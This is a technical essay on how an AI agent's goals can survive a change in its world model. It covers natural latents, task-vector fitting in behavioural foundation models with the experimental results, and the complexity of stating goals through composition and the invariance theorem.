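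Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default value that instead. Someone who valued warmth for its own sake should go on valuing it after learning that heat is disordered motion of particles. This is a recommendation rather than a requirement of logic, since an agent that stopped caring about warmth altogether would also be consistent. The default works well when the old concept corresponds to one thing in the new ontology, but less well when it corresponds to several, as for someone who valued the heat of a fire and the heat of a chili pepper as forms of warmth and then learned that they have little in common.

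A referent can be ambiguous without mattering in practice. Suppose the agent at the tray wants a round stone, and a new tray of 64 contains 16 round stones, 16 oval ones and 32 square ones. If "round" excludes ovals, picking a round stone gains 2 bits over a random pick. If it includes them, the same pick gains 1 bit, which is the most any pick could gain. The agent therefore doesn't have to decide what "round" means. If its goal were to collect every round stone, it would have to decide whether to include the ovals. The diamond maximizer faces the same kind of decision because its goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond, so it will eventually have to decide what to do with the carbon-14.

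### Agents that keep their old ontology

One objection is that an agent with a fixed prior never has an ontological crisis. All its hypotheses use the same ontology, and its utility function applies to every one. Evidence can shift probability between these hypotheses but cannot introduce a new kind of hypothesis. The agent therefore models new evidence within its old ontology, as AIXI-atomic does by positing a giant computer. If the ontology isn't flexible enough for that, the agent's predictions get worse.

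The objection correctly describes how such an agent works, but it does little to reassure a designer. AIXI-atomic's utility function never stops applying, so nothing prompts the agent to notice a problem or ask its programmers what they meant. How much this matters depends on the goal. Suppose an agent could conceive only of four-cell corridors but allowed for occasional motor failures. In a five-cell corridor, it would wrongly conclude that its motors kept failing. If its goal were to reach the right end, it could still walk right until it saw that end, because its sensors can identify it.

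Another objection is that people don't seem to have this problem, and it isn't clear why an AI should find it harder. Physics students learn that solid objects are mostly empty space and that particles are excitations of fields, and they still love their families and enjoy music.

In Arbital's account of human emotion, people have built-in ways of representing warmth, colours and other people, and their feelings respond to those representations. Learning physics gives them a second, more abstract model, to which their feelings don't automatically respond. On this account, people who learn physics keep their old ontology for daily life and use physics when they need it. This is good evidence that a mind can avoid a crisis by keeping its old concepts alongside the new ones, but much weaker evidence that minds are good at translating their goals. A designer could try to build an AI that keeps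 both sets of concepts.

People sometimes do lose the object of a goal. Someone who has tried all their life to please God and then stops believing in God cannot fix the problem by finding out what God consists of. For that person the referent is unreachable, because the new ontology contains nothing that could play the role. Some people in this position find other reasons to live as they did before, while others change their lives completely. (Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, uses ontology change as an argument against the orthogonality thesis.)

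A commenter on Arbital's page argued that the whole problem is an artefact of the diamond example. Because diamond seems so easy to define, people are tempted to write the definition into the agent by hand, which nobody expects to work for real goals. A system that learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same process to work out what one is under a new physical theory. Its beliefs about programmers would also help it interpret the theory.

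The argument is persuasive about the system's knowledge, since a capable system has to keep track of programmers and diamonds to predict and act. *Ontology lost purposes and instrumental goals* makes the related point that even an agent with a poorly defined final goal will have some well-defined instrumental goals, which survive a change of ontology because the agent needs them to operate in the world. But a system can update its concept of a diamond correctly while its goal remains attached to something else, as AIXI-atomic's does. The commenter's solution therefore works only if the goal refers to the learned concept and follows it as it changes. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world was a real problem, but thought that changes of ontology were a strange way to describe it.

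### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell ask which concepts are sure to have a translation in any later ontology, rather than how to translate a goal after the ontology has changed. They find it encouraging that different minds often arrive at similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, for instance, and neural networks appear to represent many concepts that people recognise.

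Their theorem is about latent variables, meaning quantities that a model infers instead of observing. Suppose that an old model and a new one both describe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Agreement:** both models assign the same probabilities to everything that could be observed in X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** in each model, the latent variables account for everything that connects the two parts. Once their values are known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
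- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine the old latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

If all three conditions hold, the new model's latent variables determine the old one. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable *natural* if it satisfies mediation and redundancy.

The exact version has a short proof. By redundancy, we can calculate the old variable from either X₁ or X₂ alone. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the new latent variables, so the two calculations are too. But the calculations always give the same answer, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so the answer must be constant once those variables are known. The new latent variables therefore determine the old one.

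Redundancy is also necessary if the translation has to work for every new model that satisfies the other two conditions. A new model could use an exact copy of X₁ as its latent variable, since once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. The old variable can be translated into that model only if X₁ determines it. The same argument applies to X₂.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be two weighings of the same stone from the tray on a perfect scale. Each reading reveals the stone's weight grade, and the grade fully explains why the readings agree, so the grade is a natural latent. A new ontology that merged grades 3 and 4 would violate the mediation condition, because it could not explain why a stone that weighs 3 the first time never weighs 4 the second time. Any new ontology that meets the conditions must therefore distinguish all four grades, so a goal of picking a grade 3 stone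 will survive. The theorem does not guarantee that the new ontology will distinguish isotopes, because they do not affect either reading.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring any moderately large region gives almost the same temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated regions are roughly independent once the temperature is known. So the goal of de Blanc's agent, which wanted to keep a region at a certain temperature, should survive the move to quantum physics, provided both theories predict the same behaviour for the gas. The agent would need a new way to work out temperature, but not a new goal.

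### What the theorem leaves out

Many pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. One exists only if some quantity can be calculated with certainty from either variable and accounts for all the dependence between them. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows that a little noise can rule this out. If Alice and Bob see the same coin toss, they share one bit, and each knows what it is. If there is a 1% chance that an unrelated toss replaces Bob's, their observations still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but Alice and Bob can no longer calculate any informative quantity that is certain to match.

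The theorem tolerates small violations of mediation and redundancy. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol has a coin that is equally likely to have any bias between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second set of flips almost always gives the same majority as the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first majority. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits.

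Some error is unavoidable in a noisy world. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates this error for two observers whose data follow a joint normal distribution. If a shared concept has to explain everything that connects their data, each observer's data leave some of it uncertain. The missing information approaches half a bit as the two sets of data become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. Half a bit may matter little in practice, though. It is what an observer gains by flipping a roughly fair coin 2,000 times instead of 1,000, which narrows the error in estimating the coin's bias from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.1. Few goals depend on that difference.

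The agreement condition tolerates less deviation. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes two agents who model a channel that carries a million bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2^−50, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to move either agent to the other's view. Yet the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the second's contains none. Two models can therefore have very different concepts even when it would take little evidence to switch from one model to the other.

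One reader thought this was appropriate, because a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how researchers think about the brain. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each theory and weigh the theories against each other. Both reasonably describe how a good reasoner behaves, but neither restores the guarantee for a goal that depends on the old concept.

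Agents usually replace an ontology because it has made a wrong prediction, so the old and new models will disagree about something. *Natural Latents* allows for this by requiring the models to agree only about the two parts of the world in question. Atomic theory and nuclear physics agree about most of chemistry, so if carbon is a natural latent in chemistry, it must have a translation in nuclear physics. But they disagree about what a mass spectrometer will show, which is where the question about carbon-14 arises. The theorem guarantees a translation only for the part of the concept on which the theories agree, so the designers have to decide the rest.

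Even where a translation is certain to exist, the theorem doesn't supply it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents. De Blanc's procedure can search for a map, but only in very small models. For a goal that depends on a natural latent, the remaining difficulty is finding the translation.

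## How much is lost when a reward lies outside the span of a learner's features?

For most systems, nobody can write down how to translate a goal into the system's own terms, but this is possible for behavioural foundation models. These are reinforcement learners that practise in an environment before anyone gives them a task. A short calculation then converts any later task into a list of weights on their features. For some tasks this translation is inexact, and researchers have measured how much better the models could do on them.

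### Behavioural foundation models

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, describe the usual design. A feature map φ describes each state *s* by *d* numbers, written φ(s). In their experiments with simple simulated robots, *d* was 50 or 100. The model also has a stock of policies, or rules for choosing actions. Each policy π_z has a label *z*, which is another list of *d* numbers, and training makes π_z as good as possible at earning the reward

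r_z(s) = φ(s)·z

The dot means multiplying each feature by the matching number in *z* and adding the results. If φ(s) = (2, 5) and z = (1, −1), the reward in that state is 2 − 5 = −3. We call *z* the task vector, and the feature span is the set of rewards that some *z* expresses exactly. A single neural network takes *z* as an input and represents the policies for every *z*. It is trained on how actions lead from one state to another, but not on any of the rewards it will later have to earn.

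When a user supplies a new reward *r*, the model needs a task vector *z* for it. Most earlier work finds *z* by ordinary least squares, according to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). The model takes a sample of states and their rewards (10,000 in most of the paper's experiments) and calculates the *z* that minimises the average of (φ(s)·z − r(s))². It then follows the policy π_z with no further training or planning.

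Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, compared 11 such models on 13 tasks. With good training data, the best model reached 85% of the score of an ordinary reinforcement learner trained on each task's true reward. Several kinds of error contribute to the 15% shortfall, so rewards lying outside the span explain only part of it.

### Why the model serves rewards inside the span optimally

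One network can serve so many rewards because it learns what each policy will encounter separately from what those encounters are worth. The successor features of a policy π are the features it can expect to meet from now on, with later ones discounted by the factor γ:

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action the agent takes now, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. If every state's reward is φ·z, the policy's expected total reward is ψ(s, a)·z. A policy with successor features (3, 5) has an expected total reward of 1 under the task vector (2, −1) and 7 under (−1, 2), and the model can compute both without further learning.

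Suppose a new reward lies in the span, so that r(s) = φ(s)·w in every state for some list of weights *w*. These weights fit the reward exactly, so least squares returns *w*, or other weights that give the same rewards on the sample. If training was perfect, π_w is optimal for the reward φ·w, which is *r*. If the sample was also varied enough to determine the reward everywhere, the agent follows an optimal policy for a reward it never saw in training.

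### Forward-backward representations

Successor features require features that were chosen beforehand or trained for some other purpose. A robot that might have to reach any point in a room would need one feature for every point. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid this by learning two sets of features together. The forward features F(s, a, z) describe where policy π_z will go after action *a* in state *s*, and the backward features B(s′) describe how an agent gets to state s′. Training adjusts both until F(s, a, z)·B(s′) approximates how often π_z will visit s′, with later visits counting less, relative to how common s′ is in the training data.

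The task vector z_r for a reward *r* is then the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the data. If the approximation is exact, the value of π_z for *r* is the sum of its future visit counts, each multiplied by the reward at that state. Each visit count contains the factor F(s, a, z), so this sum equals F(s, a, z)·z_r. The model defines π_z as the policy that always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. When *z* is z_r, that action has the highest true value under the policy itself, so the policy is optimal.

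This argument places no restriction on the reward, but an exact approximation may need a very large *d*. In a finite environment, a *d* larger than the number of state-action pairs is enough. In a continuous one, *d* would generally have to be infinite. Touati and colleagues note that for any finite *d*, the guarantee of exact optimality again covers only the *d*-dimensional family of rewards in the span of B. The model treats a reward uncorrelated with B as if it were zero everywhere.

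In practice, a small *d* makes goals less precise. In a simple four-room maze, Touati and Ollivier found that an agent with *d* = 25 often stopped right next to its goal rather than on it. They expect such models to capture the large-scale layout of an environment first and fine local detail last. With about 100 dimensions, an agent working from screen pixels could steer Ms. Pac-Man to positions all over the game's maze.

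### Two opposite goals, one task vector

A least-squares fit can fail badly even in a tiny example. Suppose an agent chooses once among three states, A, B and C, which it describes with two features. The table gives two opposite goals and the rewards that two task vectors produce.

| State | Features | "Reach C" | "Avoid C" | Reward under z = (1/3, 1/3) | Reward under z = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
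| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

To fit "avoid C", the agent minimises (z₁ − 1)² + (z₂ − 1)² + (z₁ + z₂)². Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2z₁ + z₂ = 1 and z₁ + 2z₂ = 1, so z = (1/3, 1/3). The goal "reach C" leads to the same two equations, so the agent picks C for both goals. This always achieves "reach C", a gain of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, over a random choice, but never achieves "avoid C", which a random choice would achieve two times in three.

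The two goals differ by the reward (1, 1, −1). Its products with each feature add up to zero over the three states, so it does not affect the fit, and both goals get the same task vector. Sikchi and colleagues describe this as the extreme case of a bad fit, in which a reward at right angles to the span becomes zero and the task vector contains no information about it.

But the agent already has a policy that avoids C. With z = (1, −1), it picks A, which is optimal, and gains about 0.58 bits. This task vector fits the reward much worse than (1/3, 1/3) does, since it gives B a reward of −1 instead of 1, but the error does no harm because the agent doesn't pick B.

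The outcome also depends on details of the fit. If the data contain one example of A for every four of B and four of C, the fit for "avoid C" becomes (−1/3, 2/3). The agent then correctly picks B, and it still picks C when the goal is to reach C. Adding a constant to the fit would also work, because "avoid C" is exactly 2 minus the sum of the two features, and the constant 2 doesn't affect which state is best.

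### How large the loss can be

Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss by the sum of three errors, each multiplied by a constant:

loss ≤ C₁ × inference error + C₂ × reward error + C₃ × approximation error

Inference error arises when the model cannot find or exactly evaluate the policy its theory specifies. Reward error is the difference between the true reward and the reward the task vector represents. Approximation error comes from imperfect training, for example when the learned successor features are wrong.

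A model that takes any task vector as input has no inference error, and the constant for its reward error is 2/(1 − γ). The reasoning is the same as for merged states. If the fitted reward is never off by more than *e*, the value of any policy is off by at most *e*/(1 − γ), and this error can count twice, once for the agent's own policy and once for the best one. With γ = 0.95, the loss can be up to 40 times the largest reward error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 leads to a loss of at most 0.4 out of a possible 20, while with an error of 0.5 the agent could lose all 20.

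An older method stores a limited number of policies, each trained for one task vector. For a new task, it evaluates all of them and, in each state, takes the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. This adds an inference error, which grows with the distance between the new task vector and the nearest stored one. Forward-backward models have no reward error in the bound, but when *d* is too small to describe all the visits exactly, the resulting error counts as inference error instead.

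Tu and colleagues prove a bound that explains why a poor fit is sometimes harmless. For an agent that follows an optimal policy for the fitted reward,

loss ≤ (difference in visited states) × (largest reward error)

The difference in visited states adds up, over all states, how many more or fewer discounted visits the agent's policy makes than an optimal one. The proof starts from the loss, which is the true reward the agent misses by visiting some states too rarely and others too often. The true reward equals the fitted reward minus the fitting error. The agent's policy is at least as good as any other under the fitted reward, so the fitted reward cannot add to the loss. The rest of the loss is the difference in visits at each state weighted by the fitting error there, and it cannot exceed the total difference times the largest error.

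In the three-state example, an agent that wrongly picks C visits C one time too many and A one time too few, a total difference of 2. The largest reward error is 2/3, so the bound is 4/3, and the actual loss is 1. With z = (1, −1), the largest reward error rises to 2, but the agent visits the same state as an optimal policy, so the loss is zero. Two policies' visits can differ by at most 2/(1 − γ) in total, so this bound is never looser than the reward term in Di Ventura and colleagues' formula, but it is harder to use because nobody knows in advance which states an optimal policy would visit.

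### The Four Rooms experiment

Di Ventura and colleagues measured the three errors in Four Rooms, a grid of 104 squares where the agent can move in four directions. The grid is small enough that they could calculate every quantity exactly. Each reward was highest at a goal square and fell off around it. For the methods based on successor features, they divided the grid into blocks and gave the agent one feature per block, equal to 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere. Blocks of 4 × 4 squares gave 9 features, blocks of 2 × 2 gave 36, and single squares gave 104.

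As the blocks shrank, the reward error fell, reaching zero when every square had its own feature. But the total error stayed similar because other errors grew. A model that takes any task vector as input has to generalise over a larger space when there are more features, and its approximation error rose. The method that stores separate policies had much less approximation error, but its inference error rose because the same few policies had to cover more possible tasks. For forward-backward models, inference error was the largest part of the total and fell as *d* increased, while approximation error rose.

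A reward can lie outside the span because it distinguishes between states that the features do not, or because it depends on the features in a way that no weighted sum can express. The block features illustrate the first case, which is the problem of grain. If exactly one feature is 1 in each state and the rest are 0, any function of the features is a weighted sum of them, so a reward outside the span must distinguish between squares in the same block. The three-state example illustrates the second case. Every state there has different features, and "avoid C" lies outside the span only because the model is restricted to weighted sums.

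Some models don't use the linear formula. In Functional Reward Encoding, a neural network reads a sample of states and rewards and produces a task vector that need not be a set of weights. Di Ventura and colleagues prove a bound for such models too, and note that compressing all possible rewards into a short list of numbers generally gives different rewards the same list. If the best policies for those rewards differ, no single policy can do well on all of them.

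### Searching for a better task vector

If a model's stock contains better policies than the fit selects, trial and error should be able to find them. Sikchi and colleagues tried this using black-box search over task vectors, with the reward as the score. They tested four models on 64 tasks, 45 of which involved a simulated humanoid body. The search improved on the fitted task vectors by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes (runs of a task).

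Their more reliable method, LoLA, starts from the least-squares task vector. It samples several task vectors near the current one, tries each from the same starting state, and moves toward those that earn more reward than the others. After 20 episodes, it improved performance by about 10% on the simpler robots and 40% on the humanoid. It has to reset the environment to states it has already visited, which is easy in a simulator but usually not in the real world. Their other method, ReLA, needs no resets and trains a small extra network to estimate the value of the part of the reward that lies outside the features' span. Its performance often dropped at first, mostly in one environment where a point moves around a plane.

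A task vector has at most a few hundred numbers, while the policy network has millions of parameters. When Sikchi and colleagues adjusted the whole network instead of the task vector, performance fell much further at the start, and the humanoid agent quickly lost what it had learned in pretraining.

These results show the minimum lost through the fit, because the search may not have found the best policy in the stock. But not all of that loss came from the span. Sikchi and colleagues also searched for task vectors using the fitted reward instead of the true one. If training had been perfect, the policy the model already used would have earned at least as much fitted reward as any other in the stock. But the search raised performance by about 10–15% with two of the models, so training had left some policies short of optimal. Searching with the true reward consistently did better, which suggests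 that errors in the fitted reward also caused part of the loss.

Search is less useful when rewards are rare. Tu and colleagues gave both methods 20 episodes per task on OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks that reward the agent only for reaching the goal. Averaged across five types of features, the success rate was 28.7% for least squares, 27.7% for LoLA and 20.8% for ReLA. This is probably because an agent that never reaches the goal gets no information about how to change its task vector.

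Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, consider an agent that can observe rewards only by acting, as when a person gives feedback. Their algorithm updates a least-squares estimate of the task vector as data arrive, and favours policies that either earn a high reward under that estimate or visit features whose weights are still uncertain. If the features describe position but not speed, for example, the agent doesn't need to try different speeds. But the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, plus noise. If it isn't, more data only make the agent more certain of a fit that may be as misleading as the one in the three-state example. LoLA can find z = (1, −1) in that example because it compares the rewards that different task vectors actually earn.

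### Getting more from the same data

Tu and colleagues also found better task vectors without any new trials. Least squares gives an error in a common, unimportant state the same weight as one in a rare, very important state. If most of the data come from low-reward states, the fit may be accurate there and badly wrong near the goal. Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares task vector and adjusts it so that the best states have higher fitted rewards than all the others. A penalty keeps the new fitted rewards close to the old ones, and the calculation takes about a second.

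The table shows average success rates (%) on the nine OGBench tasks. Each row is a different way of learning the features, and the models received either direct readings of the robot's state or only camera images.

| Features | Robot's state: least squares | Robot's state: BLS | Images: least squares | Images: BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
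| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| Forward-backward | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

Every average rose, but performance fell in 8 of the 45 combinations of task and features that used direct state readings. A forward-backward model's success rate in one large maze fell from 51.5% to 45.7%, and an ICVF model's success rate with a single cube fell from 19.5% to 13.3%. The largest gain was TD-JEPA's, also with a single cube, from 20.3% to 55.9%. Each figure averages only three training runs, so some of the small changes may be due to chance. The mixed results are consistent with the theory, which doesn't guarantee that raising the fitted rewards of the best states will make the agent visit the right ones. Tu and colleagues describe that link as an empirical observation.

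The method also improved results on tasks with more continuous rewards, in 18 of 20 tasks with simple robots and 42 of 45 with the humanoid. In one of the simple tasks, where a point has to reach the top right corner of a plane, an ICVF model's score rose from 87 to 710.

A separate test with the humanoid shows most clearly how much depends on the task vector. Tu and colleagues had a forward-backward model try to reach one of 50 target poses, keeping the policies and features the same throughout. The model succeeded 14.4% of the time with least-squares task vectors and 50% of the time when the task vector was the backward features of the target pose. BLS raised the latter to 51.6%.

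A better task vector isn't always enough. In the hardest maze, models that saw only images almost never succeeded with either method. They may have had no suitable policy, or their features may have left out something important.

### Features that grow alike

Training can shrink the span. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, studied features trained to predict their own next values from the agent's actions. A feature map that assigned zeros to every state would predict perfectly but be useless. Standard precautions prevented this total collapse, but Jajoo and colleagues found that the features of different states still became more alike as training went on.

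This reduces the range of rewards that the model can handle. Suppose two states have the features (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). Giving the first state a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1 requires the task vector (−100, 100). The reward is still in the span, but an error of 0.01 in one feature now changes the fitted reward by 1. If the two states' features become identical, no task vector can give them different rewards.

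The paper's remedy is a penalty that pushes the features to be uncorrelated and similar in size. Even a small penalty raised performance significantly. With 512 features each, the resulting model averaged 586 over 16 tasks, and two leading alternatives averaged 576 and 580. A model with 512 features from an untrained network averaged 170. The number of features is therefore a weak indicator of whether they span useful rewards.

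More features can make the fit worse. Tu and colleagues trained HILP models with different numbers of features on a medium-sized maze and gave each the same number of reward samples. Least squares succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features, 25.3% with 200 and 9.2% with 500. With BLS, the success rate stayed between about 80% and 88% at every size, so the larger models had learned policies that could solve the maze, but least squares failed to select them.

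### Task vector, policies or features?

When an agent does badly on a reward outside the span of its features, the problem may lie in the task vector, the set of available policies, or the information in the features, and each has a different remedy. If the same model does well with another task vector, it could already pursue the goal, but the original task vector represented that goal poorly. The experiments above show that this is common, and that a second of computation or a few dozen trials can often recover a good part of the lost performance.

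Sometimes no task vector works. Add a fourth state, D, to the earlier example and give it the features (2/3, 2/3), the average of the features of A, B and C. Under any task vector, D's reward is the average of the other three, so it can never be the highest. If the goal is to reach D, searching over task vectors is futile because the agent has no policy that picks D. But no other state has D's features, so a rule could use them to identify D. The agent needs a new policy, which requires training but no new information.

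If two states have the same features but different rewards, the problem is in the features themselves. This is a hard limit only if whatever chooses the actions also can't distinguish the two states. In Four Rooms, the policies receive the agent's exact square as input, so a new policy trained on the true reward could still learn to reach a particular square.

The tray of 64 stones shows why you can't tell from a failed fit which problem an agent has. Suppose an agent uses a linear function of its four stored features (red, round, smooth and heavy), plus a constant, to fit the reward for each of its three goals. When the goal is a stone of weight grade 3, the fit gives heavy stones a reward of 1/2 and light stones 0. The agent picks a heavy stone and gains 1 bit, the most its features allow. When the goal is a stone of isotope A, the fit gives every stone a reward of 1/2, so the agent picks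 at random and gains nothing. When the goal is a stone with an odd number of the four properties, the fit is also 1/2 for every stone, because no single property changes the chance of an odd total. An agent that could combine the same four features nonlinearly would gain a full bit on the odd-number goal but still nothing on the isotope goal.

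## Does it matter if a goal can be stated only as a long combination of features?

On the tray of 64 stones, a linear learner gained nothing when its goal was a stone with an odd number of the properties red, round, smooth and heavy. The same four features are enough for an agent that can combine them by exclusive-or, an operation that takes two yes-or-no values and gives yes if exactly one is yes. The agent combines red with round, the result with smooth, and that result with heavy. For a blue, round, smooth, heavy stone, the three steps give yes, no and yes, so the stone has an odd number of the properties. Half of the stones pass this test, so an agent that applies it gains the full 1 bit over a random pick, using three operations per stone.

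The example suggests a general argument that having to combine features only adds work. If the system's description of the world already contains everything a goal depends on, some combination of features expresses the goal, and a system with enough time can use it. The argument is sound, but the work required ranges from three operations to more than any physical computer could perform. A goal can also take little work in one respect and a prohibitive amount in another.

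### Building concepts from a few parts

For a fixed number of yes-or-no features, exclusive-or, "and" and the constant "yes" are enough to build every possible yes-or-no rule. For inputs of any length, there are universal systems, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. One of the smallest is combinatory logic, which Moses Schönfinkel, John von Neumann and Haskell Curry invented independently. *Combinatory Chemistry* (2020) gives its rules, which rewrite strings of symbols. Two are enough:

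- K f g becomes f.
- S f g x becomes f x (g x).

Systems like this bear on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument, in *The Language of Thought* (1975), that learning cannot increase expressive power. He reasoned that to learn a concept is to form and test a hypothesis about what falls under it. But a learner who can form the hypothesis can already represent whatever the concept picks out, so learning only selects among things the learner could express from the start. Fodor also thought that few everyday concepts break down into simpler ones, and he concluded that most of them must be innate.

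The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi replied in *The Computational Origin of Representation* (2021) that a tiny base can encode any computable concept. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey, gives Piantadosi's encoding of "or", which uses only the symbols S and K. Let K stand for false and K K for true. Then (S S)(K (K K)) behaves as "or", because applying it to two values x and y gives x y K. If x is false, this is K y K, which becomes y. If x is true, it is K K y K, which becomes K K, or true. S and K have nothing to do with truth by themselves, so the meaning comes entirely from how the expressions behave. The same two symbols can also express exclusive-or, and therefore the test for an odd number of properties.

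Piantadosi does not dispute Fodor's premise. A learner that starts with S and K could express "or" before learning it, and its expressive power never grows. But Fodor's conclusion about innate concepts no longer follows, because the base contains no everyday concepts. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) makes a similar argument with Rule 110, a universal system made of rows of black and white squares. If the concept of a dachshund is a computational object, some pattern of squares expresses it.

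The answer depends on whether a concept is only a computational object. Fodor held that what a concept refers to depends on its causal connections with the world, and rewriting symbols cannot supply those. In the tray example, no expression built from the combinators S and K can distinguish two stones that give the agent identical data. Universal building blocks like these can express every computable function of a system's inputs, so they solve the problem of composition, but they don't help when the goal is absent.

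A system that can express a concept may still fail to find the expression. According to the survey, Piantadosi's method computes new encodings for each domain and cannot reuse them. There are so many possible expressions that researchers in practice restrict the search to one domain.

### The invariance theorem

How much longer can a goal's description be in a badly suited ontology than in a well-suited one? For universal languages, the invariance theorem gives an upper limit. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved it independently in the 1960s, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts. Let K₁(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x in language 1, and K₂(x) the same for language 2. Then, for every x,

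K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof is short. Because language 1 is universal, someone can write an interpreter in it that runs any program of language 2. Take the shortest program for x in language 2 and put the interpreter in front of it. The result is a program in language 1 that produces x, and its extra length is the length of the interpreter. Swapping the languages gives a limit in the other direction.

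Suppose the interpreter takes 100,000 bits. A goal that takes 10 million bits in one language takes at most 1% more in the other. But a goal that takes 50 bits in one might take 100,050 in the other, so the theorem gives only a loose bound for short descriptions. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of a text like *War and Peace* practically the same in all of them.

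The theorem doesn't guarantee that a language is reasonable, though. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to make the constant as large as one likes. Given a universal language and a string that only a long program can produce in it, one can define a new language that is identical except that one very short program now produces that string. This can even reverse which of two strings is simpler. Any particular goal is therefore short in some language, so whether stating it takes a long combination of features depends on the ontology as well as the goal.

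If we treat human concepts as one language and an AI's features as another, the interpreter describes human concepts in terms of those features. It could be very long, and Wentworth reads Yudkowsky as expecting that it would be. But a system would need only one interpreter for all the goals people can state. With 1,000 goals, a 100,000-bit interpreter adds an average of 100 bits per goal.

The theorem also limits only the length of descriptions, so the translated program may run much more slowly. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that can't store intermediate results and repeat operations as often as needed.

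### Most goals have no short description in any language

With *n* yes-or-no features, there are 2^*n* possible descriptions of a state, and a goal is a list that marks each description as a success or a failure. The agent's four features give 16 descriptions and 65,536 possible goals. With 20 features, the list has about a million entries. In any programming language, fewer than one in 1,000 of these lists can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the list, because there are so few short programs. With 100 features, a typical goal would take about 10^30 bits to write down, far more than all the world's computers could store.

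So composition doesn't help with a typical goal over 100 features, even though every such goal is a combination of features the system represents. The goals people give to machines are not typical in this sense. If someone can explain a goal in a book of a million characters, the goal has a description of under 10 million bits, and by the invariance theorem, switching to another universal language adds at most a constant number of bits to that length.

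### Four costs

Using a goal that a system can express only as a combination of features involves up to four kinds of work: stating the goal, evaluating whether an outcome meets it, learning the combination from examples, and finding an outcome that meets it. For a given goal, some of these can be easy while others are hard.

| Goal | Stating it | Evaluating an outcome | Learning it from examples | Finding an outcome |
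|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros | a page of code | well under a second | no successes to learn from | about 2^512 trials |
| A number from an arbitrary list of a million | the whole list | one lookup | about one example per entry | read out any entry |
| An odd number of 30 given features | name the features | 29 exclusive-ors | very hard for gradient descent, easy for algebra | change at most one feature |
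| A chess position from which White can force a win | the rules of chess | often far too long | approximate | set up a checkmate in one |

The chess example is unusual because finding a good outcome is easier than evaluating an arbitrary one. An agent that can choose the position can pick one in which the win is obvious, while an agent that has to evaluate a million given positions can't avoid the hard ones.

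### Goals that are easy to check but hard to reach

Arbital describes the goal of making a hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero. The hash is SHA-512, a standard procedure that turns any file into 512 random-looking bits. Nobody could measure that state, but if a file replaces it, the goal becomes easy to check and is still practically impossible to achieve. A random file hashes to zero with probability 2^−512, so finding a file that does is a gain of 512 bits. Since *m* blind trials gain at most log₂ *m* bits, a machine that tested 10^18 files a second for the age of the universe would gain about 118 bits. No known attack does much better than trial and error.

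The strong version of Arbital's orthogonality thesis is that an agent is as tractable as its goal, where a goal's tractability means how easy it is to work out which actions would achieve it. Someone with no interest in paperclips would easily work out how to make them if aliens paid a million dollars for each one. But no payment would help them make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because no outcome satisfies that goal, even though it takes only one sentence to state. The thesis concerns which agents could exist, so it leaves open how hard it would be to train an agent to have a given goal.

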